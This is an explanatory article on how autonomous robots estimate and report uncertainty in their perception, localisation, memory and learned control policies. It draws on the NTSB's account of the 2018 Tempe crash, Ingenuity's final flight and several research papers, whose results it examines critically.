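# How autonomous robots estimate and communicate their own uncertainty in high-stakes use

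## What it means for a robot to know its own limits

An autonomous robot turns sensor readings into movement without a person steering it, and any step in that process can go wrong. Roboticists use the word introspection for a robot's estimate, made while it operates, of how reliable its perception, decisions or skills are. The term does not imply consciousness. Research on introspection covers how to compute these estimates, check them against what happens, choose what the robot does when estimated reliability is low, and show people what it is about to do. Introspection matters most where a mistake can injure someone or end a mission.

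### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV carrying an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the collision but never reached a stable classification of what she was.

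| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown ("other") | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
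| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class (a vehicle in a lane follows the lane). Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the adjacent lane. A correct label would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were at a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could infer that goal only by tracking them continuously as pedestrians.

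By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s². The system then delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began, only a sound 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, so the unstable label was only part of what led to the crash.

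The car logged no sensor or system fault on the trip. Each label was a single best guess, and when a label changed, the path forecaster used the change only as a reason to discard history. A useful measure of doubt would have counted these changes as evidence of uncertainty. From 44.7 mph, the car needs about 42 metres to stop if it brakes at up to 7 m/s² and braking builds up no faster than the system's ordinary limit of 5 m/s³. At that speed, it covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB's braking tests give a similar figure, about 2 seconds before impact, for an attentive driver using the full brakes. The measure would therefore have had to trigger slowing between roughly 3.8 and 2.1 seconds before impact, while every path the software predicted still missed the car.

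Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and a car that braked whenever an object's label changed might have been undrivable. After the crash, Uber instead changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and remove the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. None of these changes needed an uncertainty estimate. The reason to add one is to handle failures that nobody has yet thought to fix.

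### Where error gets in

Driving software commonly runs perception, prediction, planning and control in sequence (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*). Sensors give perception noisy readings that miss objects hidden behind others. Perception turns the readings into a state estimate, which consists of the robot's own position and a list of objects with their positions, speeds and labels. It can mislabel an object or miss it entirely. Prediction adds assumptions about how objects move. The planner can then work flawlessly from a wrong forecast, and control can fail even on a good plan when a wheel slips or a gripper loses its hold. In Tempe, the trouble began in perception, and prediction made it much worse.

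One remedy is for each stage of the system to pass its uncertainty to the next along with its answer. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) introduced HAICU, a path forecaster that receives the probability of every class instead of only the most likely label. Its forecasts improved where labels were unreliable, with no loss of overall accuracy. Shah and colleagues compared HAICU with Trajectron++, which has the same backbone but receives no class probabilities. On driving data that include real class probabilities, the best of five HAICU forecasts missed the true path by an average of 0.63 metres over three seconds, compared with 0.72 metres for Trajectron++.

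A second test paired HAICU and Trajectron++ with the same planner in a simulation where each move changes what the car meets next. The planner handled complex scenes better with HAICU, and in one example the car kept smoothly to its lane where it swerved with Trajectron++. Because the simulated scenes carry no class probabilities, this result is better evidence for the value of well-calibrated forecasts in general than for the value of passing on uncertainty about class labels.

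A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. It learns most of the steps from image to movement together, largely from recorded demonstrations. It need not produce a list of labelled objects, so an engineer checking the log may find no label that flickers between one object and another. Errors can come from an ambiguous instruction, such as one that doesn't specify which cup to pick up, a scene unlike the demonstrations, demonstrations that conflict with each other, or physical contact that does not go as expected.

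Some robots combine language, separate skills and a model of the scene. According to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), one mistaken match between a phrase and an object can corrupt such a robot's task description, the input to its skill and its updated scene model together. Checks that share the mistake will then agree with one another even though they are wrong. The paper also argues against giving such a robot a single confidence score, because the score doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the request, the skill or the scene.

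### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation, and more training data does not remove it. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) give the example of a learned depth estimator applied to a shadowed part of a scene. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and the right data can reduce it. Their example is a network trained only on outdoor scenes that must divide an indoor image into floor, wall and furniture. The indoor image is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the training data. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the model rather than the input, and it can be high even when the input is not out-of-distribution. For example, stereo vision struggles to judge the depth of a blank wall, however familiar, because the method assumes texture.

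Checking whether something is unlike the training data is also getting harder. Many robot models now start from networks trained on internet-scale data, and roboticists often cannot see what that data included, as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a VLA's epistemic uncertainty as doubt about which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation. Aleatoric uncertainty arises, for example, when demonstrators did the task in several valid ways. Even a competent policy (the software that turns observations into actions) may then spread its probability over many actions.

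Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty deserves more attention. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026), a paper on robots that map a place while locating themselves in it, calls epistemic uncertainty arguably more critical for decisions in unknown situations. Rabiee and Biswas stress aleatoric uncertainty because better perception software cannot remove it, so the planner has to allow for it. The right priority seems to depend on the robot. Epistemic uncertainty matters more for a robot entering a building it has never mapped, while aleatoric uncertainty from glare and dust matters more for one that repeats the same warehouse route every night.

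Measuring something additional can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, even though this uncertainty is often called "irreducible". A robot can often do this by moving closer or switching on a lamp. A second look does much less for epistemic uncertainty, since the same gap in the model tends to produce the same wrong answer. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, warns that confusing the two kinds of uncertainty leads a robot to the wrong physical response.

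In simulation, Uber's later software correctly classified the woman in the Tempe crash at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact. If the simulation fairly reproduced what the sensors received, most of the original software's doubt was epistemic and better software could have removed it, even though her distance and the darkness suggest noise.

### Four capacities that people confuse

People who say a robot "knows when it is unsure" tend to conflate several abilities that engineers have to build and test separately. Estimating uncertainty means attaching a number to an output before anyone can tell whether the output is right. Detecting failure means judging during an attempt that it is going wrong. Either can occur without the other. A robot arm that has learned to lift a mug by the handle or the rim may be very unsure which grip it will use, yet succeed with either. A classifier that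 is nearly certain of a wrong label gives no warning of the error. The Uber software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision, but had not acted on any uncertainty before then.

Reporting internal state means telling a person what the robot has perceived, what mode it is in and what it plans to do. Uber's car logged enough data for investigators to reconstruct the crash. Its operator's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but she had no indication that the object's label kept changing or that the software was delaying braking. A report can also mislead, as when a robot described by Sinha and colleagues produces a plausible plan and then takes actions that contradict it.

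Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from the way it moves. Sinha and colleagues distinguish it from predictability, which is how well the motion matches what people expect once they already know the goal. Neither depends on the robot being right, and a robot can move legibly towards the wrong object. In Tempe the car lost about 1.6 mph between 3.9 and 1.2 seconds before impact, because it had a right turn planned at the next intersection. An observer would have been mistaken to take that slowing as a sign that the car had detected the woman.

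### What high stakes demand of a self-estimate

The stakes are higher when the harm is irreversible, there is little time to react, or nobody is at hand to step in. These conditions do not always occur together. A household robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, an example from Sinha and colleagues, may do irreversible harm with a parent in the next room. A robot in a flooded mine may have hours to react but no one who can reach it. Someone at hand also has to be paying attention. The Tempe operator sat behind the wheel, but she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the centre console.

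Under such conditions, a robot has to estimate its uncertainty early enough for the response to work, as in Tempe, where the deadline was two seconds. The estimates also have to rank situations correctly, with more doubt where failure is more likely. Finally, they have to match real frequencies, so that 90% of the cases given 90% confidence turn out right. This is called calibration. Estimates can rank situations correctly without being calibrated, as when a detector reports half the true probability of failure for every scene. They can also be calibrated without ranking situations, as when a detector reports the average failure rate for every scene.

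The last requirement is that the robot's confidence must guide its actions, and a small calculation shows why this depends on the other requirements. *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, by Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, considers a robot that can either stop or go when there may be an obstacle ahead. Suppose the probability of an obstacle is p, the penalty for a needless stop is 1, and the penalty for driving into the obstacle is R. The expected penalty is R × p for going and 1 − p for stopping, so the robot should go only if p is below 1/(1 + R). If R is 3, the threshold is 25%. If R is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the robot must be able to tell a probability of one in two thousand from one in two hundred. The worse the possible harm, the more the choice depends on the extreme end of the confidence scale, where errors are rare and a test set has few examples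 to check against.

### Introspective classification

Introspection in working field robots goes back to Morris's 2007 doctoral thesis, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, on robots for mines and tunnels that monitored their own computational state. Grimmett, Paul and colleagues applied the idea to perception in a 2013 conference paper, *Knowing When We Don't Know*, which preceded the longer study that contains the stop-or-go calculation. They call a classifier introspective if it is confident when right and highly uncertain whenever it is wrong. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) used the classifier's input instead of its output, training a second network to predict from camera images when a drone's vision would fail.

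The main experiment by Grimmett and colleagues shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a robot knows its limits. They trained seven standard classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, and all seven classified 400 held-out images without error. They then tested the classifiers on five kinds of road sign absent from the training data and measured uncertainty by normalised entropy, which runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for equal confidence in both answers. LogitBoost, a method that combines many simple rules into one decision boundary, averaged between 0.008 and 0.059 on the five new signs. A value of 0.02 corresponds to about 99.8% confidence in one of two wrong answers. A non-linear Gaussian process classifier was much less certain, averaging between 0.55 and 0.93.

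They attribute the gap to how the methods handle alternative boundaries between the classes. LogitBoost uses a single boundary, so it treats a strange input far from that boundary as an easy case. A Gaussian process averages over all the boundaries that fit the training data. Those boundaries agree near the data and diverge away from it, which pulls the average towards 50%. This protection depends on how well the classifier measures distance. Among the unseen signs, the 70 km/h sign, which resembles the lorry sign, produced the least uncertainty.

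The original paper also concluded that more introspective classifiers made better decisions, but Grimmett and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in a corrigendum. A setting in the calibration software had kept one family of classifiers, support vector machines, from returning almost any probability below 0.0025, and had pushed some values down to practically zero. Probabilities in this range determine whether to stop or go when a collision is considered more than about 400 times as bad as a needless stop. With the setting corrected, more introspective classifiers no longer made consistently better decisions. Only the random forest avoided catastrophic errors on all three test sets of traffic lights, pedestrians and cars, and it did so because it was uncertain about everything.

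The corrigendum adds a simulation of two invented classifiers, each wrong a quarter of the time. One spreads its errors evenly over all levels of confidence, and the other errs only when it is unsure. The second never incurred a higher total penalty than the first, however heavily collisions were penalized. So it is worth having a classifier whose errors are concentrated where it is unsure, but none of the seven real classifiers did this well enough to be both safe and useful.

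## Estimating uncertainty in sensing and localisation

Most mobile robots already compute one kind of uncertainty when they estimate their position. They often use a probabilistic filter, which combines sensor readings over time and stores a variance alongside its estimate. The Kalman filter is a widely used example. When the robot moves, the filter shifts its position estimate by the distance travelled and increases the variance to allow for errors such as wheel slip. When a sensor reading arrives, the filter moves the estimate towards the reading and reduces the variance.

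### How a filter becomes overconfident

Suppose a robot measures its distance from a wall with two sensors whose errors have standard deviations of 20 cm and 10 cm. The filter weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which gives the first reading 20% of the weight and the second 80%. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate has a variance of 1/(1/20² + 1/10²) = 80 cm², or a standard deviation of 8.9 cm. This is lower than the more accurate sensor's 10 cm because the errors partly cancel.

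If a single cause, such as a wall that reflects poorly, produces all the error in both sensors, the errors always point the same way and cannot cancel. The true standard deviation of the combined estimate is then 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 cm, but the filter still reports 8.9 cm. The true distance lies outside the filter's 95% range about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The robot would do better to ignore the weaker sensor. Even partial correlation can make the combined estimate worse than the better sensor alone, and with these weights it does so once the correlation exceeds about 0.31.

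When sensor readings share an error, taking more of them widens the gap between a filter's reported uncertainty and its actual error. Suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 10 cm. After 100 readings, a filter that assumes independent errors reports a standard deviation of 1 cm. But if the sensor is mounted 5 cm too far forward, every reading contains the same 5 cm error, which averaging can't remove. Under the filter's estimate, an error this large has a probability below one in a million.

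In a standard Kalman filter, the variance depends on the noise levels that an engineer entered, not on the readings, so it does not increase when the sensors disagree. If the two sensors reported 3 m and 5 m, the filter would return 4.6 m with the same standard deviation of 8.9 cm.

Engineers can detect overconfidence with a consistency test. They run the robot where they can measure its true position, square each error, and divide the squared error by the variance the filter reported at that moment. For a single quantity such as distance, the results should average about 1. With the fully correlated sensors, they average 144/80 = 1.8. Over 50 independent trials, the average for a correct filter would fall between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of cases, so 1.8 would be good evidence of a problem.

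During normal operation nobody knows the true position, so the robot can only compare its readings with one another. This catches the readings of 3 m and 5 m, because their difference is about nine times the standard deviation of 22 cm expected for independent errors. It is much worse at catching shared errors. If the errors are fully correlated, the difference between the two sensors has a standard deviation of only 10 cm, so the readings agree more closely than independent errors would predict, and an alarm that responds only to large disagreements will not go off.

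A robot that localises by camera can also underestimate its uncertainty. It matches points in one image to the same points in the next, and the usual variance calculation assumes that every match is right. Rabiee and Biswas point out that this calculation gives only a lower bound on the uncertainty, the Cramér–Rao bound. Real errors are often much larger, particularly when matches are wrong or the assumed noise model doesn't fit.

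### Uncertainty from neural networks

A neural network that estimates depth or labels objects does not automatically produce a trustworthy variance. Researchers have several general tools for adding one, but *CoMet* (Chun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes uncertainty estimation as "still far from solved even in simpler classification systems".

One of these tools is the Gaussian process, whose predictions remained uncertain for unfamiliar road signs in the experiment by Grimmett and colleagues. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. To use the method on images, engineers compress each image to a few features and keep only some of the examples. An unusual detail that the compression removes cannot raise the estimated uncertainty.

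An ensemble is several copies of one network, each trained from a different random starting point. The copies tend to agree on inputs like the training data and diverge on others, so engineers use their disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Dropout at run time gets a similar effect from one trained network. The software switches off a random selection of the network's units, runs the input through, and repeats with different selections. Dropout avoids training several networks, but both methods multiply the computation for every image by the number of copies or repeats.

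Neither method can detect an error that all its versions share. If the training data mislead every version in the same way, the versions will agree on a wrong answer, much like the two range sensors. Dropout's versions also share their weights, which limits how much they can differ.

To turn disagreement between networks into a probability of error, Rabiee and Biswas use a formula that adds a second variance for the noise in each network's own answer. The engineer has to choose the size of this variance. Suppose three networks place an obstacle at 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 metres, which gives a standard deviation of 0.16 metres. If that were the only uncertainty, the probability of an error of more than 1 metre would be about one in a billion. If the engineer sets the standard deviation of the noise to 0.5 metres, the probability rises to about 6%, so this setting can affect the result far more than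 the measured disagreement does.

### Learning to predict the robot's own errors

Rabiee and Biswas leave the perception software as it is and train a separate neural network to predict the software's errors from raw sensor data. They call this introspective perception. It can work with any perception software, including software that doesn't contain a neural network.

The robot first records its sensor data and perception output while it works. It can then label the errors without human help by comparing sensors. If a few robots in a fleet carry an expensive lidar, which measures distance with laser light, the difference between the lidar's depth and the cameras' depth approximates the cameras' error. A slow but accurate program run on the recorded data can also provide the reference in place of the lidar.

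The robot can also check an earlier estimate against a later one, because its estimate of where it was ten seconds ago improves as more data arrive. The second network learns from errors labelled in either way which kinds of input lead to which errors. On later trips it predicts the likely error for each image, and the robot can give doubtful readings less weight or pass the prediction to a route planner.

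#### Stereo depth

Stereo depth software infers distance from the difference between two camera views. Rabiee and Biswas collected about 120,000 frames by driving a wheeled robot more than 1.4 km indoors and outdoors, using a Kinect depth camera as the reference. One of their networks examines small patches of the left camera's image and predicts whether the depth estimate for each patch is about right, too short or too long. An estimate that is too short can make the robot stop unnecessarily, and one that is too long can let it drive into an obstacle.

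The network correctly predicted that reflections in a puddle would produce false obstacles. When Rabiee and Biswas grouped the cases it flagged, one of the two main groups was reflections and lens glare, and the other was dark stripes along the bottom of walls. Nobody had listed these causes for the network, so the grouping also gives engineers a way to find faults they had not thought of.

A further test compared how well the second network, an ensemble and dropout predicted the failures of GA-Net, a neural network for stereo depth, in a simulated city and in a simulated neighbourhood absent from the training data. A pixel counted as a failure if its estimated depth was wrong by more than 1 metre. The ensemble had three copies and dropout used three repeats, both with the noise setting tuned on training data.

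In the city, the published recall scores are 0.87 for the second network, 0.85 for the ensemble and 0.80 for dropout. These make all three methods look better at finding failures than they are. The published scores fit together if each is an average over failing pixels and sound pixels, with failures making up about 2.5% of pixels in the city and 5% in the neighbourhood. Separating the two groups gives these approximate results for the failing pixels:

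| Method | City: failures flagged | City: alarms correct | New neighbourhood: failures flagged | New neighbourhood: alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second network | 80% | 27% | 74% | 25% |
| Ensemble | 74% | 34% | 72% | 36% |
| Dropout | 67% | 19% | 72% | 28% |

The second network caught the most failures, but about three in four of its alarms were false. The ensemble missed slightly more failures but raised fewer false alarms, especially in the new neighbourhood. The second network's probabilities fitted the actual errors best in both places, as measured by log-likelihood. Without the tuned noise setting, dropout flagged almost nothing.

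The second network's clearest advantage is speed. It took 17 milliseconds per image, compared with 245 for either alternative. The 17 milliseconds appear to exclude GA-Net, which the robot has to run anyway. If one run of GA-Net takes a third of the ensemble's time, the total rises to about 98 milliseconds, so the robot gets its depth and error estimates about 2.5 times as fast, rather than 15 times.

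#### Visual localisation

ORB-SLAM is a popular program for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) with cameras. It matches distinctive points across images and searches for the camera positions that best explain where those points appear. A point's reprojection error is the distance between where it should appear and where it does appear. Some points are much less reliable than others. For example, points on the edge of the robot's own shadow are sharp and easy to match, but they move with the robot.

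Rabiee and Biswas built a version called IV-SLAM, in which a second network predicts the reprojection error across the whole image. Its training labels come from the program's later, better estimate of the route. They test that estimate for consistency with a lidar-based one, rejecting it where the two differ by more than the reported uncertainty allows at the 5% level. A Gaussian process, which can handle a task this small, then fills in the errors between the matched points.

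IV-SLAM uses the predicted error c, which runs from 0 to 1, to limit each point's influence. The penalty for a reprojection error grows with the square of the error up to a threshold θ, and only linearly beyond it. IV-SLAM sets θ to (1 − c)/(1 + c) times its maximum, so a point with a predicted error of 0.5 gets a third of the maximum threshold, and a point with a predicted error of 1 has no influence.

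Over more than 7 km of recordings from a university campus, split between training and testing, IV-SLAM reduced the relative translation error from 9.2% to 5.9%. The mean distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres on campus and from 313 to 450 metres in simulation. On KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings with few difficult scenes, IV-SLAM and the baseline both had a translation error of 0.77%. The benefit seems to come mainly from scenes with glare, shadows, reflections and moving people. The campus test used new trips under the same range of conditions as the training data, so it doesn't show how well IV-SLAM would work somewhere new.

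In two of the simulated drives, IV-SLAM lost track of its position more often than ORB-SLAM. Few points stay in view during a fast turn, and IV-SLAM had rejected some of those on the asphalt without finding replacements. ORB-SLAM kept tracking, but with large errors. If the robot can stop safely, losing track is better than continuing with large errors, because it reveals the problem.

Errors in the method's reference data also lead to wrong labels. If the lidar and the cameras both miss a glass door, the robot labels a wrong depth as correct. The second network needs retraining when the perception software changes, and it can fail on inputs unlike its own training data. Rabiee and Biswas argue that it may not fail in the same places as the network it checks, because its task is easier. It can learn that an image is too dark for reliable depth without estimating the depth. This argument is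 more convincing for poor images than for unfamiliar ones, where both networks lack relevant training data.

### Predicting failures in flight

Daftry and colleagues had earlier tested a similar idea on a drone flying through dense forest. The drone built a 3D map from a single forward-facing camera and followed the best of 78 possible paths, each 5 metres long. For training, they added a stereo camera as the reference. They scored each image by the share of paths that the single-camera system correctly classed as clear or blocked.

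Daftry and colleagues used 60,000 images from summer and winter, 50,000 of them for training. They kept consecutive images together when splitting the data, since near-identical frames in the training and test sets would have made the test too easy. The second network received each still image and the apparent motion between frames. A simpler classifier then converted the network's output into a failure score between 0 and 1.

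When the failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone abandoned its planned path and made emergency movements for three seconds at a time until the score improved. It moved without rotating, because rotation degrades depth estimates from a single camera, and it tried different directions to escape bad lighting. Flying at 1.5 m/s on a light tether, the drone averaged more than 1,000 metres, or about 11 minutes, before its pilot had to prevent a crash. It did better with the failure score than without it, especially where the trees were densest.

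The flights do not show whether the drone crashed less because of the predictions or because of the movements themselves. A drone that made the same movements at random times might also have crashed less, and Daftry and colleagues did not report such a comparison. They tested the predictions separately on recorded images, discarding images in order of predicted unreliability and measuring the depth error in the rest. Their network's ranking worked better than one based on the depth software's own variance. When they repeated the test with a much less accurate depth method, that method's own variance did little better than chance.

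The network can also reject an image before the depth software processes it, whereas a filter's variance or an ensemble's disagreement is available only after the estimator has run.

### Ingenuity's last flight

Predicting that an image is unreliable helps most when the robot can soon get a better one. NASA's Ingenuity Mars helicopter could not do so on its 72nd and last flight, on January 18, 2024. It navigated by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Engineers designed this system for flat, pebbly terrain and up to five test flights, but on the last flight the helicopter was among steep sand ripples with few visible features.

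According to NASA (2024), the flight was a short vertical hop. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began its descent after 19 seconds. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and communication had stopped. Later photographs indicate that it was moving sideways at high speed when it landed. It most likely hit the slope of a ripple and tipped so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

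The available data also fit other scenarios. SpaceNews reported that Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, named "visually bland terrain" as the root cause and said steep local slopes may have contributed.

A shortage of features is among the easier perception problems to detect, because software can count the features it is tracking. Deciding how to respond is harder. An aircraft that loses its visual reference can estimate its speed for a while by adding up accelerometer readings, but errors in those readings accumulate. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² would become 1.2 m/s over the 12 seconds between Ingenuity's loss of features and the end of the flight. A well-calibrated filter would report this growing uncertainty, but it could not replace the missing speed measurement.

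NASA's account does not include the uncertainty that Ingenuity's software computed, so it is unclear whether the system was overconfident or correctly reported that its estimate was bad. Either way, a warning one second into the descent left few options. A warning before take-off would have been more useful, particularly because the flight was a vertical hop and the helicopter would land on much the same ground it took off from.

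### Uncertainty in a robot's memory

Perception errors can also do harm long after the robot has left the scene. *Clearing up a robot’s fuzzy memory* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to fetch a defibrillator that it has stored as a fire extinguisher. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) presents UQ-DAAAM, a system designed to find and correct such entries. It extends DAAAM, the memory system from *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment* (2025). DAAAM maps objects in 3D and stores a description of each, written by a vision-language model, a network that can describe images in words.

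UQ-DAAAM captions each object from three views. A text encoder turns each caption into a vector of length 1, and captions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system then lengthens a vector if the captioning model assigned low probabilities to the words in its caption. The uncertainty score is the logarithm of the squared volume that the vectors span. For two captions that the model produced with full confidence, the squared volume is 1 − s², where s is their similarity. This is about 0.10 when s is 0.95, and 0.75 when s is 0.5.

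If the score exceeds a threshold, the system captions up to two more views in which the object is large and central. It selects these from images the robot has already recorded, so the robot doesn't move to get a better look. A language model then merges the captions, favouring the additional views in a conflict and keeping both alternatives when only the first three captions disagree.

In one test, early captions described an object on a roof as a security camera and as a squirrel, but further views showed it was a chimney. For an animal sculpture, the merged caption kept both "giraffe" and "horse".

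Zhang and colleagues tested the system on seven outdoor recordings of up to 36 minutes and 1.6 km. They asked it what the robot had seen, where and when. The three refinement methods in the table differ in how they choose objects for extra views.

| Method | Correct descriptive answers | Average position error | Average time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAAM, no extra views | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.79 min |
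| Extra views for objects with poor images | 73.8% | 40.1 m | 1.73 min |
| Extra views chosen by EigenScore, an existing uncertainty score | 74.3% | 39.7 m | 1.68 min |
| UQ-DAAAM | 76.1% | 37.8 m | 1.59 min |

UQ-DAAAM did best overall, but extra views without any uncertainty score produced about half of its gain in correct answers over DAAAM. On the longest recordings, its average position error was 59 metres, compared with 53 for DAAAM. Its overall average error of 38 metres is still far too large for a robot that has to find a nearby defibrillator.

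The paper reports that 92.3% of the initially uncertain objects fell below the uncertainty threshold after refinement, compared with 34.2% when choosing objects by image quality and 5.6% when choosing them at random. This measures whether UQ-DAAAM's own uncertainty score fell, not whether the new descriptions were correct. The random method also spread its extra views over all objects, so many uncertain ones would have received none.

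The formula makes the score even easier to lower. If the captioning model is fully confident in a new caption, almost any overlap with the earlier captions lowers the score, even if the new caption is wrong.

A separate test on questions about single images provides better evidence. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one 75% to 85% of the time, depending on the question set. The score is therefore useful, though EigenScore ranked answers about equally well.

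The threshold may not transfer well between places. Zhang and colleagues set it so that the most uncertain 20% of objects in a calibration set would exceed it, but the system selected 34.6% of objects in the seven recordings. The system kept up with the camera during the drives, processing 13.5 frames per second on one powerful graphics card. But in these experiments the additional captioning ran only as the program shut down, so the corrections would have come too late for decisions on the same trip.

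UQ-DAAAM also uses the same captioning model for every view. If that model mistakes a defibrillator for a fire extinguisher from every angle, the captions agree and the uncertainty score stays low. Finding this error would require a different source of information, such as another sensor, another model or a person.

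## Estimating uncertainty in learned control policies

Software could also measure a VLA's uncertainty by running it several times on the same camera images and comparing the proposed movements. However, the movements may differ only because there are several valid ways to do the task. If half of the demonstrators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, a well-trained policy should propose both routes. Consistent movements aren't necessarily correct either, since a badly trained policy may propose the same wrong one every time.

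Some of the spread comes from bad proposals. In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) sampled several movements at each step from the VLA π0 and trained a small model to predict how far each one was from what a demonstrator would have done. On ten simulated tasks, π0 normally succeeded in 56% of attempts. Executing the movement with the smallest predicted deviation raised this to 73%, while picking one at random gave 57%. The size of the spread alone doesn't show how much of it comes from having several acceptable movements to choose from.

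### Confidence from action tokens

Some VLAs write each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes words. OpenVLA, an open-source example, describes a movement by seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and gives every bin a probability. The entropy of one number is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

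where v runs over the 256 bins. H is 0 if one bin has all the probability and about 5.5 if all bins are equally likely. It costs almost nothing to compute, but both ambiguity and ignorance can raise it.

In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy predicts failure on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They averaged entropy over all seven numbers and over a whole rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. They then calculated AUROC, which measures how often a randomly chosen failed rollout has higher average entropy than a randomly chosen successful one. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, the AUROC was 0.468, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

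An average hides short periods of high uncertainty. Suppose a failed rollout of 500 steps has an entropy of 0.5, except for 50 steps at 2.0 when the robot misses its grasp. Its average entropy is 0.65, so a successful rollout with a steady entropy of 0.7 looks more uncertain than the failed one.

Tang and colleagues instead average the entropy over a short sliding window and use the highest window average in the rollout. In the example, the highest 50-step average is 2.0 for the failed rollout and 0.7 for the successful one. On LIBERO-10, a 70-step window raised the AUROC to 0.699. Using the single highest entropy value did worse than averaging over the whole rollout, because successful rollouts also contain brief spikes.

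Two refinements raised the result to 0.838. One changes the weight of steps where a number switches sign, which can indicate shaky movement. The other searches for the best settings, including a weight for each of the seven numbers. The search gave the gripper the highest weight in all four of LIBERO's task sets, which fits the idea that many failures happen during grasping. The evidence on shaky movement is weaker, because in two of the four sets the search put nearly all the weight on steps without a sign change.

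Rollout length may explain part of the improvement. A failed rollout often runs until the time limit, so it contains more windows than a successful one, which makes a high maximum more likely. Tang and colleagues report no correction for this.

### Whether confidence matches success

AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) measures the calibration of four token-based VLAs on LIBERO. It averages the probabilities of the tokens chosen for the first movement and treats the result as the VLA's confidence, or estimated probability of completing the task. It then sorts the 500 attempts in each task set into 12 bins by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across the bins.

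Training does not directly make the probability a policy assigns to its next movement match its chance of finishing the task. OpenVLA and another VLA, MolmoAct, had lower calibration error on task sets where they succeeded more often, partly because their average confidence was closer to their success rate there. The other two VLAs, whose tokens encode movements in a compressed form, showed no clear pattern.

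Zollo and Zemel tried two corrections. In the first, a language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, and the VLA's confidence is averaged over all 20 versions. The robot still follows the original wording. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%, but the effects on the other VLAs were smaller and less consistent.

The second correction adapts Platt scaling, which replaces a confidence c with 1/(1 + e^−(ac + b)) and fits a and b to attempts with known outcomes. Zollo and Zemel used 100 such attempts per task set and fitted a separate a and b for each of the seven numbers, because the calibration error varied up to twofold between them. This consistently beat a single correction for the overall confidence, and lowered the error by almost 20% in some cases.

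Confidence was most informative about halfway through a rollout. Early on, the VLA had observed little of the scene. Late in a failed rollout, its confidence in its next movement could be high even though the robot could no longer complete the task. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence fell sharply before the robot touched the bottle and stayed low until the robot knocked it over. A rule that stops the robot when confidence is low near an object might have prevented this, but it would also have stopped an attempt that later succeeded.

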